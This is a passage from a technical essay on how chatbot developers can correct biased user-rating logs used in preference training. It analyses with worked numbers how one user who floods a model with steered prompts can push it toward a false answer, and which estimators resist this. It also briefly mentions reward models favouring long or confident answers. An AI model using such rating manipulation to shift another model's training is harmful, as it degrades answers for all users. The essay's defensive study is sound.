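The method avoids huge weights because it doesn't convert the log from one policy's proportions to another's. Its loss equals the ordinary loss on average, so it approaches the same solution with less noise. If the sampling distribution determines which response DPO ranks first, as in the dry cleaner example, this method will learn that ranking too.

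### What the paired methods assume about the log

DRPO's guarantees require independent records, each with two responses drawn independently from a single reference policy. When that policy is unknown or a mixture, as in many product logs, Xu and colleagues suggest estimating it by fine-tuning a model on the logged responses. The propensities then become another estimate that can be wrong, whereas a company that recorded them when sampling the responses would know them.

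The proofs also assume that the importance weights never exceed some fixed limit. This is reasonable for short answers from similar models, but for long answers, even if a limit exists, it may be too high for the guarantee to be useful at any realistic sample size.

Finally, the records contain no variable for the user. DRPO takes the prompt as given and assumes that a rater then judges the two responses, with preferences that depend only on the prompt and those responses. Its double robustness protects against mistakes about the reference policy or average preferences, but not against confounding between users' prompts and their tastes.

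## Do these corrections still work when the rater steers the sampling?

These corrections work in part. If the log holds everything the model was conditioned on, weighting by propensities corrects for the extra copies of a response that a steered prompt produces. It doesn't reduce the weight a rater gains by interacting more often than other people, and it can't correct dishonest ratings. If the steering text is missing from the log, the usual estimators can rank a false answer above a true one.

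### One user against 990

This example and its figures are invented. A model answers a neutrally worded factual question with a true answer, A, 99% of the time and a false answer, B, 1% of the time. In the log, 990 users have each asked this question once, and they approve of A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Another user has sent a steered prompt 100 times, and that prompt makes each answer 50% likely. This user approves of every B and rejects every A. Users rate every answer, and the expected counts are as follows.

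| | A shown | A approved | B shown | B approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 neutral interactions | 980.1 | 784.08 | 9.9 | 1.98 |
| 100 steered interactions | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The steering user accounts for 9% of the interactions but 83% of the B answers. Raw approval is therefore $51.98/59.9 \approx 0.87$ for B and $784.08/1030.1 \approx 0.76$ for A. Even 52 steered interactions would have put B ahead.

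Now suppose the company knows the propensity of each answer in its full context. To estimate the value of always answering B, inverse propensity scoring divides the ordinary users' approvals by 0.01 and the steering user's by 0.5:

$$\frac{1}{1090}\Big(\frac{1.98}{0.01}+\frac{50}{0.5}\Big)=\frac{198+100}{1090}\approx 0.27$$

The same calculation gives 0.73 for A, so the true answer is ahead again. The steering user's share of the weight on B falls from 83% to 9%, which is exactly their share of the interactions. They would need about 594 steered interactions, instead of 52, to put B ahead of A under this estimator.

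The estimate of 0.27 is still above the 0.20 that ordinary users would give, but it is correct for this log. If the model always answered B, 27% of the interactions in the log would end in approval, because 100 of them come from one person who likes B. Xu and colleagues' DRPO also averages over logged prompts, so a person who sends 100 prompts counts 100 times.

A company that wants to count people instead can average within each user before averaging across users. With $U$ users and $n_u$ interactions from user $u$,

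$$\hat V=\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u}\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i \in u} w_i s_i = \frac{198+1}{991}\approx 0.20$$

and A's estimate rises to 0.80. The steering user has a thousandth of the weight. This works only if the company can tell that one person was behind all 100 interactions. Spread over 100 accounts, they would bring the estimate back to 0.27.

### When the log omits the steering text

The steering text may sit in custom instructions, stored memory or an earlier turn that the training team didn't save. The team might also have reduced each prompt to its plain question in order to group similar records. It would then use a propensity of 0.01 for every B answer:

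$$\frac{1.98+50}{0.01 \times 1090}\approx 4.77$$

An approval rate can't exceed 1, so this result at least shows that something is wrong. So does the average importance weight, which should be close to 1 but is 5.5.

Some standard corrections hide the problem. Self-normalising, for example, cancels the weight that all B answers share, which leaves the raw approval of 0.87.

A doubly robust estimate does no better if the team fits both its propensity model and its rating model to the log without the steering text. The method can correct for an error in one model, but this omission makes both wrong. The fitted propensity of B is $59.9/1090$, or 5.5%, and the rating model predicts 0.87 for B. The actual ratings of B also average 0.87, so the correction term is zero and the estimate stays at 0.87.

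| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw approval | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Full-context propensities | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Neutral propensities used throughout | 0.73 | 4.77 |
| The same, self-normalised | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Doubly robust, both parts fitted without the steering text | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Doubly robust, full-context propensities but the same rating model | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Full-context propensities, equal weight per user | 0.80 | 0.20 |

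The second doubly robust row resembles the test in which Lin and colleagues trained the rating model on reversed ratings. They compare the reversal to hostile fans "brigading" a celebrity's posts. Their method still worked because an experimenter had assigned the texts to readers at random. They write that without random assignment, the method needs a dataset that records every confounder, which is rare for text.

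### The price in variance

B is so rare under the neutral prompt that the corrected estimate depends on about ten answers. Among the 990 ordinary users alone, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2/0.01-0.2^2}{990}}\approx 0.14$$

compared with 0.013 for A. That is precise enough to rank the two answers, which are 0.6 apart, but B's true approval could plausibly be 5% or 40%. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 50,000 users.

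Steered prompts can help here if the people who send them are honest. Suppose 100 ordinary users had each sent the steered prompt, and its wording didn't affect their judgment. They would have seen B about 50 times, and their ratings alone would give a standard error of about 0.06. A company that discards every steered prompt therefore loses some of its best evidence about rare answers.

A standard error is also too small if the company treats one person's 100 interactions as 100 independent opinions. *RAW* (2026), which measures how users react when a model refuses a request, shows that repeat users are common in public chat logs. In its largest group of 36,410 WildChat conversations, 92.9% came from an internet address that appeared more than once. The paper therefore treats each address as a cluster when calculating the uncertainty of its doubly robust estimates. This changes the width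 of the intervals but not the estimates.

Repeat users can also create an apparent effect. *RAW* compares refused prompts with similar prompts that the model answered, and in many of these pairs both prompts come from the same address. In one of its three largest groups, the estimated effect was positive. When *RAW* paired only prompts from different addresses, the estimate fell to 1.9, with an interval from −3.5 to 7.3. The paper attributes the original effect to persistence in individual users' behaviour. The pairs from different addresses were somewhat less closely matched, so the sizes of the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

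### What no weight repairs

Importance weights change how much each rating counts. They don't change who gave it. The earlier example of experts, laypeople and jargon shows where this matters. Full-context propensities correct jargon's overall approval from the logged 69% to the true 50%. Users approved of jargon in 592 niche conversations and 26 ordinary ones, so the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{2000}\Big(\frac{592}{0.8}+\frac{26}{0.1}\Big)=0.50$$

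But the estimate for niche questions alone is still 74%, because nine in ten people who ask them are experts. The weights correct for how often the model used jargon with each kind of question, but nothing in the log distinguishes experts from everyone else.

Correcting for selective rating requires a different propensity, the probability that a user gives feedback. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, estimate this for actions such as copying an answer. Users often copy good factual answers but seldom copy good replies in casual conversation, so an uncopied reply there is weak evidence of dissatisfaction. The method trains one model to predict whether the user was satisfied and another to predict whether the user would act. For every uncopied answer, it uses both predictions to split the record among three explanations: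 the user was satisfied but passive, dissatisfied and passive, or dissatisfied but ready to copy a better answer.

If those probabilities are right, the resulting loss equals, on average, the loss the developer would get from everyone's true opinions. But they are hard to estimate because, as with thumbs ratings, many combinations of satisfaction and willingness to act fit the same counts, so separating the two depends on the model's assumptions. Wang and colleagues tested the method by hiding labels in public preference datasets, where the true answers were known. The method takes each prompt and response as given, so it doesn't address steering.

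Nor can any weight supply a rating for a better answer, C, that neither prompt ever produced.

The remaining problem arises in training. Even a perfect estimator would show that B suits the steered context, because the only person who used that prompt always approved of B. A policy with separate probabilities for each context could learn to answer B there and A everywhere else. But a language model uses the same weights in every context, and *LLM Hypnosis* showed experimentally that feedback on steered prompts can also change responses to neutral ones. Propensities correct the estimate of what users think of an answer in each context, but they don't control how training in one context affects the model's answers in others.

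### Reweighting by the neutral prompt

One way to reduce the influence of steered records is to multiply each by the response's probability under the neutral prompt divided by its probability under the prompt the user actually sent. With $x$ as the full context and $x_0$ as the neutral version,

$$w=\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x_0)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

A steered B answer gets a weight of $0.01/0.5=0.02$ and a steered A answer gets $0.99/0.5=1.98$. The steering user's 50 B answers then count as 1 and the 50 A answers count as 99, as if the user had sent the neutral prompt 100 times. B's weighted approval is $(1.98+1)/(9.9+1)\approx 0.27$, the same as with full-context propensities. Neutral-prompt reweighting is therefore another form of the same correction and leaves the same gap between 0.27 and 0.20.

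Reweighting may achieve less in training than one would expect from the 0.02 weight. At the start of KTO, a thumbs-down on A raises the probability of B just as a thumbs-up on B does. With an even split, each of the steering user's 100 ratings contributes half a unit, for a total push of 50 towards B in the steered context. After reweighting, the approvals of B contribute only 0.5, but the rejections of A contribute 49.5, so the total is still 50. Capping the weights at 1 reduces it to 25.5. To remove most of the push, a developer must also reduce the weight of the rejections, for instance by giving every record from a steered prompt the lower weight of 0.02. *LLM Hypnosis* tested no such reweighting, so its effect on a real model is unknown.

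Computing the weight is also harder for real text than for two fixed answers. A steered response may repeat phrases from its prompt, which can make its exact wording almost impossible under the neutral prompt even if its claim is ordinary. A developer could instead sample many responses to the neutral prompt and count how many make the claim. But if the true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 samples will make it.

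The greatest difficulty is deciding what counts as neutral. Suppose a user asks how to get wax out of a silk tablecloth. The model's advice for silk might appear in 90% of answers to this question, but in only 0.1% of answers to the same question without the word "silk". If the developer treats "silk" as steering, 900 honest ratings of that advice count as one. The user's rating may also depend on the request. Someone who asked for a limerick about candle wax may rate it highly, but that isn't evidence that people with a stained tablecloth would like one.

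Legitimate requests are meant to change the model's answers and routinely do, so a large gap between the two probabilities doesn't show bad intent. A classifier for hostile steering can also flag mostly legitimate prompts when hostile ones are rare. If one rated prompt in 1,000 is hostile, and the classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the others, only about 4% of the prompts it flags will be hostile.

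### Bounds when something is missing

If a company can't recover the missing context, it can use sensitivity analysis to ask how strong the hidden influence would have to be to change its conclusion. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use hormone replacement therapy to show why this matters. Observational data suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but a randomised trial had to stop the treatment early because heart disease had increased.

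Let $\tilde p$ be the propensity that the logged data imply, and $p$ the true propensity, which may also depend on how the user would rate the response. The marginal sensitivity model assumes that the odds of the two differ by at most a factor $\Gamma$:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\le\frac{p/(1-p)}{\tilde p/(1-\tilde p)}\le\Gamma$$

At $\Gamma=1$ there is no hidden confounding. For larger values, the true inverse propensity $1/p$ can lie anywhere between

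$$1+\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big(\frac{1}{\tilde p}-1\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad 1+\Gamma\Big(\frac{1}{\tilde p}-1\Big)$$

The analyst tries every combination of weights in this range and reports the lowest and highest estimates.

In the worked example without the steering text, $\tilde p$ for B is 5.5%. The model actually gave B in 17% of the interactions whose user would approve of it, because these include the steering user's interactions, and in 1% of those whose user would reject it. The odds of B in the second group are 5.8 times smaller than the odds computed from $\tilde p$, so the sensitivity model holds only if $\Gamma$ is at least 5.8. With normalised weights, the bounds are as follows.

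| $\Gamma$ | Approval of A | Approval of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 87% |
| 1.4 | 75–77% | 78–93% |
| 2 | 75–78% | 64–96% |
| 5.8 | 71–81% | 21–99% |

At the correct value, the interval for B contains 27% but is far too wide to estimate B's approval. The analysis is more useful as a warning that even weak hidden confounding could account for B's apparent lead over A, which is no longer certain once $\Gamma$ exceeds about 1.4. Kallus and Zhou's method chooses the policy with the best worst-case result relative to a baseline. With "always answer A" as the baseline, it would keep A at any $\Gamma$ above about 1.4. They prove that, if $\Gamma$ is large enough, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline apart from sampling error.

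The data don't determine the right $\Gamma$. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves the choice to policymakers' prior beliefs. A less subjective approach, which Kallus and Zhou also mention, is to leave out a logged variable and see how much the propensities change. A chatbot company could do this by removing the stored memory from conversations that have it and rescoring the same responses.

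A single $\Gamma$ also works poorly when only one user steers, because it has to be large enough for the most extreme user and then allows the same distortion for everyone. Kallus and Zhou offer a version that also limits the total deviation across all records, for cases where confounding affects only a few records. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness and Overlap* (2025) addresses the same weakness. Its model lets the strength of confounding vary between people and allows some to have a true propensity of 0 or 1, as happens when a user's prompt dictates the answer.

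Long conversations are harder still. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati et al., 2020) gives an example in which a hidden trait slightly affects every decision and completely determines the outcome, while the decisions themselves have no effect. With $\Gamma=2$, an estimate from the log would put the success rate of always taking one particular action at 59% after one decision and 97% after ten. The true rate is 50% in both cases, and more data wouldn't remove the error.

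The bounds are much tighter if hidden confounding affects only one known decision. Namkoong and colleagues simulated sepsis patients whose doctors used unrecorded information only when deciding whether to start antibiotics. Their method could still show that antibiotics were better up to a $\Gamma$ of 5.6, while a simpler bound could do so only up to 1.75. Chatbots rarely fit this pattern, because any memory or system prompt missing from the log probably affected every response. But if the log is complete, there is no hidden confounding, because the model sampled each response with probabilities that depend only on recorded text.

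### Instruments and proxies

An instrument is something that changes which response people see, has no connection with who they are, and affects their ratings only through the response. Random assignment to one of two system prompts can serve as one. Suppose that in the worked example a second system prompt raises B's probability from 1% to 11% for the neutral question and leaves the steered prompt at 50%. The company assigns interactions to the two system prompts at random. B's overall share rises by 9.1 points and approval falls by 5.4 points, so the estimated effect of showing B instead of A is

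$$\frac{-0.0545}{0.0908}\approx -0.6$$

This is the true difference among ordinary users. The company didn't need to see the steering text, because the instrument didn't change the steering user's answers, so they cancelled out of the comparison. If the second system prompt had also raised the steered probability by ten points, the estimate would have been −0.45, the same as the difference between 0.27 and 0.73.

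The method is imprecise, since with 1,090 interactions the standard error would be about 0.3. It also fails if the new system prompt changes the tone of every answer, because the calculation would then count users' reactions to the tone as reactions to B. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends instruments against reward hacking, where a reward model favours long, heavily formatted or confident answers. Such an instrument would have to improve answers without affecting their length or style, and few changes to a language model do that.

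Another approach uses two imperfect signs of the hidden trait. *Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* (2024) uses language models to infer both from text. A chatbot company might estimate a user's expertise from old conversations and, separately, from a profile. Under certain conditions, two such proxies are enough to recover a causal effect even though neither measures the trait accurately. One condition is that the proxies agree only because of the hidden trait. If both come from the same message, they may share errors. A dishonest user can also falsify their profile.

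### Using the model's own randomness

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) avoids estimating the hidden trait. Because a chatbot samples its responses, the paper treats every interaction as a "micro experiment" with one participant. The company logs the response it showed, a response it could have shown instead, and their relative probabilities. Both responses come from the same context, so the user's traits can't explain which one appeared. The comparison remains valid even if the log omits the context and the variables that influenced both responses.

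The result is an average over the users in the log and the pairs of responses the model generated for them. The estimated effect of a feature also includes the effects of anything that tends to occur with it. If friendly answers are usually longer, for example, the estimated effect of friendliness includes the effect of the extra length.

This solves the missing-text problem in the worked example, but not the problem of whose opinion counts. Suppose the company draws two responses to each message, shows one at random and logs both. The two differ in about 2% of neutral interactions and in half of the steered ones, which gives about 20 informative pairs from ordinary users and 50 from the steering user. Showing B instead of A changes approval by −0.6 for the ordinary users and by +1 for the steering user. The average effect is

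$$\frac{19.6\times(-0.6)+50\times 1}{69.6}\approx +0.55$$

Each of these comparisons is a fair experiment, yet the average favours the false answer. The even split makes steering effective and also gives the steering user the most informative pairs. If each person with an informative pair counts once, the average is −0.52.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study users who choose which model answers them in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*. They combine a small experiment that assigns models at random with a simulator that runs every model on stored prompts. The experiment shows how people rate particular outputs, and the simulator shows which outputs each model would give. They prove that these two sources are enough to estimate each model's value. The large, confounded log isn't needed, but it can reduce the error.

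One experiment used 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles, with simulated readers. Regret was the average amount by which the recommended model fell short of the best one for each article. With 2,000 log entries and only 20 randomised ratings, a method that pooled both had a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the randomised ratings alone. With 200 randomised ratings, using them alone was slightly better, at 0.0121, while the pooled method stayed at 0.0128.

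Doubly robust correction had mixed results in the same test. It reduced the typical error in a model's estimated value from 0.048 to 0.039 when the rating model came from the log. When the rating model came from the small experiment, the correction nearly doubled the error, from 0.084 to 0.161, because the correction term was so noisy.

The experiment randomises the model but not the prompt, so a participant who steers is rating responses to their own steered prompt. Jin and Syrgkanis also restrict their proof to single exchanges. To replay another model at the fifth turn of a conversation, the simulator would need the replies the user would have written to that model's first four answers, which no log contains.

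## What should a pipeline log and randomise?

Most corrections for steered sampling depend on facts that a company can easily record when it serves a response but can seldom recover later. Answering other questions requires data that ordinary use rarely produces, such as laypeople's ratings of the answers that experts usually see. To get such data, a company has to randomise some of what users see or ask other people to rate the responses.

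### What to log

| Item | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Full context, including retrieved documents and tool results | Computing propensities and replaying another model on the same input |
| Model version, temperature and truncation settings | Telling logging policies apart |
| Token IDs and the probability of each sampled token | Computing importance weights |
| Every response shown, including regenerated and unrated ones | Measuring how often users rate and which draws they discard |
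| A pseudonymous user ID | Counting people instead of messages |

Jin and Syrgkanis note that replay suits language models because a company can often store prompts, retrieved documents and tool results as fixed inputs. The company has to save the text itself, because a web page may change after the model reads it.

The probabilities take little space. If a token's ID and its probability need four bytes each, a 500-token response adds 4 kilobytes and a million such responses add 4 gigabytes. The IDs are needed because software that turns the finished text back into tokens may divide it differently, and the new sequence has a different probability. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) therefore recommends passing token IDs to the training software. It also recommends choosing responses for training without regard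 to how they turned out, whereas Cursor discarded invalid tool calls.

Temperature controls how varied sampling is. Suppose one token decides between freezing and ironing, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares these numbers and rescales them, so ironing appears only 16% of the time. An importance weight based on 0.3 would be about half the correct size.

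Companies already use sampling probabilities in reinforcement learning. For example, Nie and colleagues include a ratio between the generating and training policies in their loss. But in that step a reward model scores fresh responses, and no chatbot company appears to have described logging sampling probabilities for the responses its users rate.

A pipeline that doesn't log these probabilities has to estimate them later. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this for a health chatbot that seven students used. They wanted to know whether the chatbot should use tools such as web search more often, so they trained classifiers to estimate how likely it had been to use a tool or to give a detailed answer. The estimated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average for tools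 and 5 for style. The error in the tool probabilities carries over into every estimate of how a different tool policy would perform.

Public preference datasets don't seem to include propensities either. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes each row of Chatbot Arena's public dataset as a prompt, two model names and the winner. Each NVIDIA HelpSteer record that Chen and colleagues used contains a prompt, a response and quality scores. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes PRISM and HH-RLHF as pairs of responses with one preferred. Researchers can sometimes recompute the propensities if the model is public and they know its settings, but the next two problems can make the results wrong.

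### Responses that truncation rules out

Chatbots often sample only from the likeliest tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of them, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The software then rescales the probabilities of the tokens it kept. With $h$ as the text so far and $C$ as the set of allowed tokens, the probability of drawing token $a$ is

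$$\mu(a \mid h) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a \in C\}\,\pi(a \mid h)}{\sum_{b \in C} \pi(b \mid h)}$$

Suppose the first token decides which advice follows, and the model gives freezing 0.60, ironing 0.32, scrubbing 0.05 and white spirit 0.03. With $p = 0.9$, the software keeps only freezing and ironing, which then appear 65% and 35% of the time. Scrubbing never appears, although the model's own probabilities would put it in one answer in 20, so importance weighting cannot be used to estimate what users think of it. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the correction applies only to responses that the truncated sampler could have produced.

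Truncation also changes the propensities of the responses that do appear. If the allowed tokens hold 98% of the probability at each step, the software draws a 200-token answer with $1/0.98^{200}$, or about 57, times the model's own probability for it. An importance weight that used the model's own probability as the propensity would be too large by the same factor.

A company therefore has to log the probability after truncation, but its software may not supply it. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that version 1 of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, couldn't directly return the adjusted probabilities used for sampling, so they wrote a patch.

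Turning truncation off for a small random share of traffic would restore coverage but produce some strange answers. Restricting the new policy to the tokens the sampler was allowed to choose would make the probabilities comparable but leave the excluded responses untested. According to jaeminson's *(모델 요약) DeepSeek-V3.2*, a summary of the DeepSeek-V3.2 paper, the model's developers kept the sampling mask during training to apply this restriction.

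### When two programs disagree about the same text

Companies usually serve a model with one program and train it with another. Even with identical weights, the programs can assign different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this to differences in low-level code, numerical precision and the order in which the programs add numbers, which affects the result because computers round after each step. Yao and colleagues found tokens to which the serving program, vLLM, gave a probability of 1 and the training program gave 0.

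Small gaps also matter if they all go in the same direction. A 1% error per token compounds to a factor of 7 over 200 tokens, although independent errors of that size would mostly cancel and leave the total about 15% off.

The simplest precaution is to save the probabilities when the serving program samples the response, instead of recomputing them in the training program. Developers can also make the two programs compute exactly the same probabilities, but this made reinforcement learning 2.4 times slower in vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*. *IsoExec* (2026), also from vLLM, later introduced a shared set of rules and low-level code for the same purpose.

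Sampling from an outdated model version can harm training more than software differences such as compressed weights. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle for 40 steps. With up-to-date samples, it solved 46.5% of test problems. When the sampler used compressed weights, which add rounding error, the uncorrected model solved 26.4%, and importance weighting raised this to 43.2%. When the sampler kept the original weights throughout training, the uncorrected model solved 0.2%, and importance weighting raised this to 20.9%. The rounding error stayed about the same size during training, but the gap between old and new weights kept growing.

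A useful warning sign is the effective sample size, which measures how much information remains after weighting. As a share of the log, it is

$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}$$

In the earlier example, where the target policy raised ironing from 30% to 80% of answers, this share is 46%, so 1,000 logged answers are worth about 460 fresh ones. On a larger Qwen model, importance weighting began to fail at the step where the share fell below one half. That threshold comes from short training runs with automatic rewards, so it is at best a rough guide for user ratings. The share is easy to collect, and Swift's *training inference mismatch* documents an option that logs it without changing training.

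### Randomising what users see

A side-by-side comparison of responses from two policies shows which response a user prefers in a context the user created. The pipeline has to generate an extra response, and the user needs some patience to compare the two. ChatGPT shows its users such pairs, and Meta's annotators compare responses from a pool of models.

The company should also randomise which response appears on the left, since raters may systematically favour one side. If users always continue a conversation from the response they prefer, that response stays in the context, so their tastes influence every later response. Meta's team avoided this in tests with annotators by randomly choosing which response to continue from. Doing the same with ordinary users would often leave them with the answer they had just rejected.

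Exploratory responses can show how users rate answers that the current policy rarely gives. Suppose a random share $\varepsilon$ of requests goes to a more varied policy $\pi_e$. The propensity is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0(y \mid x) + \varepsilon\,\pi_e(y \mid x)$$

In the white-spirit example, if 2% of the 10,000 requests go to a policy that chooses evenly among four answers, white spirit's propensity rises from 0.1% to about 0.6% and the standard error falls from 26 percentage points to 11. About 200 users receive an exploratory answer. The company can exclude answers that fail a safety check, but it then learns nothing about how users would rate them.

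A/B tests are common, and Meta typically gives each version of its character model about 10% of traffic. Jin and Syrgkanis observe that experiments overriding users' choice of model stay small because they disrupt the service. With exploration, the person who wrote the prompt still rates the response.

### Asking for ratings at random

A company can measure selective rating by asking for ratings on a random sample of responses. In the earlier example, freezing satisfied 80% of users and ironing 70%, but voluntary thumbs ratings showed 44% approval for freezing and 65% for ironing. Suppose the company instead asks a random sample of users, and half of the satisfied users and 40% of the others reply. Approval is then 83% for freezing and 74% for ironing, which is close to the true satisfaction rates and in the right order.

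Requests don't remove the problem entirely, because some people ignore them. If the company assumes nothing about those people, the true approval rate for freezing could be anywhere from 40% to 92%. The company should therefore log every request, including unanswered ones. Requests also interrupt users, which is a reason to keep them rare.

The Alexa scores showed that direct requests get many more replies than buttons do. Ozolcer and Bae's participants rated 280 of 350 turns, but they had volunteered for a study. No chatbot company seems to have published a comparison of randomly requested and voluntary ratings.

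Ozolcer and Bae also corrected for the missing ratings. They extended the doubly robust estimator with a model $\hat p_t$ of the chance that the user rates turn $t$:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\hat q(x_t,\pi) + \frac{m_t}{\hat p_t}\,w_t\big(s_t - \hat q(x_t,y_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat q(x_t,\pi)$ is the predicted rating under the target policy, and $m_t$ is 1 if the user rated the turn and 0 if not. A rating from someone who had a one-in-four chance of rating counts four times. The correction assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users with the same recorded features are equally likely to rate. If the company requests ratings at random, it at least knows the chance that it asked for one.

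Their estimates suggest that always using tools had the highest overall value, but lowered satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations among users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The estimate of harm is unreliable because it comes from seven people divided into four groups, but it is still a reason to report results by group.

### What search and recommendation learned

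Search engines faced a similar problem earlier, because people click on results near the top partly because they see them first. The standard model divides the chance of a click into two factors:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{relevant} \mid \text{item, user}) \times P(\text{examined} \mid \text{position})$$

The second factor is a position-bias propensity. A search engine can measure it by randomly swapping results between positions. If the same results get clicks 12% of the time in first place and 3% in fourth, users examine fourth place a quarter as often. Each click in fourth place should count four times as much as a click in first.

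Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025), in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, explain that companies may resist even this because teams plan experiments months ahead and managers are reluctant to use limited traffic for exploration. At the travel site Viator, they instead had GPT-4o-mini score the relevance of results from 8,439 searches, then compared click rates at different positions among results with the same score. A ranking system trained with the resulting propensities did no better than the existing one on a standard measure of ranking quality, but about 2% better on a version that gives more weight to bookings from lower positions. Both results come from logs, and the team had not yet run a live test.

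Recommendation systems have the further problem that people choose what to rate, so whether a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". In 2016, Tobias Schnabel and colleagues proposed weighting each rating by the inverse of the chance that it would appear in the data.

In Li and Dean's simulations, estimating those chances with help from a second, unbiased set of yes-or-no ratings reduced prediction error by 23.1%. The error barely improved when they estimated the chances from the biased ratings alone, or when they just added the unbiased ratings to the training data. For a chatbot company, this suggests using randomly requested ratings to calibrate the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as for training. The gain in practice would probably be smaller, because the simulated second dataset had no selection bias and covered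 the same users and items as the first.

Position-bias corrections also don't adjust for the searcher's own influence on which results appear. The person who clicks on a result has usually typed the query, and the corrections take that query as given.

### Ratings from people who did not write the prompt

A company can remove the prompt writer's influence by taking a prompt from the log, stripping out the steering text, sampling new answers to the neutral prompt and assigning them at random to other raters. This breaks the link between what people ask and how they judge the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with mismatched examples suggests that even a modest amount of such data could help.

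The raters should also see some logged answers that the neutral prompt rarely produces. In the example with one steering user, showing the false answer to 25 independent raters would reduce the standard error of its approval from 14 points to 8.

OpenAI already relied mostly on independent raters for InstructGPT. Meta's annotators also rate responses in users' conversations with its AI characters. They see the character's description and the conversation so far, so they judge each response in the context the user created. Neither company has described resampling responses to a neutral version of the prompt.

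Nie and colleagues tested how many annotators each comparison needs by having three people judge each pair of responses. On test pairs where all three agreed, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71%, whether it learned from unanimous pairs only or from one randomly chosen label per pair. When they tested on single labels, accuracy stayed at about 59–60%, so the improvement hardly showed. This suggests collecting repeat ratings for the test set first, at least for subjective qualities such as how engaging a response is.

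The main loss is the author's knowledge of what they wanted, which is often better than anyone else's. Someone who tried to get wax out of a tablecloth knows whether the ironing worked, while another rater can judge only whether the advice sounds plausible. Meta's data may contain some evidence of this private knowledge. Its latest reward model correctly predicted 75% of annotators' choices in other people's conversations, but only 65% in their own. Nie and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the changing nature of live conversation, and either explanation is possible.

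Independent raters can also share biases, such as the stress-related shifts that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal a shared shift, which is a reason to record who rated what and when. The two researchers note that existing datasets don't reliably include rater IDs and often lack detailed records of how tasks reached raters.

A sensible compromise is to store the author's rating and the independent raters' ratings in separate fields. Independent raters can decide whether a factual claim is true, and the author's rating can count for more on tone, length and whether the answer solved the problem. The company can collect both on a random sample of responses and measure how often they disagree.

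### Changing one feature at a time

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want developers to intervene in the data instead of just gathering whatever users produce. Their gold standard is to assign prompts and responses at random across a representative population. They also propose generating two responses that differ in only one feature, such as jargon, and balancing these comparisons across groups of users. For a feature $k$, the quantity of interest is

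$$\mathrm{AMCE}_k = \int \mathbb{E}\big[L(Z^k=1,\; Z'^k=0,\; Z^{-k}=Z'^{-k}=z)\big]\, m(z)\, dz$$

This average marginal component effect is the chance that a response with the feature beats an otherwise identical response without it, averaged over the other features $z$ with weights $m(z)$. In the jargon example, experts wrote most of the niche questions, which made jargon look more popular than it was. Assigning the same pairs to equal numbers of experts and laypeople would remove that error.

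Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for reasons. They also suggest concentrating on the cases where the model is least certain, which would save effort. But choosing cases by uncertainty creates another form of selection, so the pipeline should give every case a nonzero chance of being chosen and log that chance.

They present these proposals as a research agenda and didn't test them. Changing only one feature of a response is also difficult. For example, a plain-language version of a technical answer is usually longer. Nie and colleagues take a simpler step in this direction by filtering out pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis.

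### Privacy and consent

The full context is the most useful and most sensitive part of the log. It may include details of a person's health problems, their employer's documents and months of stored memory. With independent rating, strangers also read some of this.

Before annotation or training, Meta's team runs automatic checks meant to keep identifying information out of the data. A company can't recompute the original propensity from an edited context, but it still has the token probabilities if it saved them when it served the response. It needs the original text to calculate a new model's probability of the same response, so if it deletes conversations after 30 days, it has to score new models within that time.

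The user ID can be a random code, with the key that links it to an account stored separately. Changing the codes every month would make people harder to trace, but someone active all year would then count as 12 people. The content of a conversation may still identify the user.

Ozolcer and Bae obtained ethics approval and informed consent from seven students, and they released logs with identifying details removed. Asking millions of customers would be much harder, but a chatbot company could still ask separately for permission to store full contexts, show them to human raters and try exploratory responses. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, and propensity weights for the responses can't correct for that difference.

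## How can the weight of any one rater be limited?

Logging and randomisation help a company find out what its raters want, but it can also limit each rater's influence without knowing their aims. The main difficulties are that one person can have many accounts, and that honest people with unusual needs may lose influence along with hostile raters.

### Caps and equal weights

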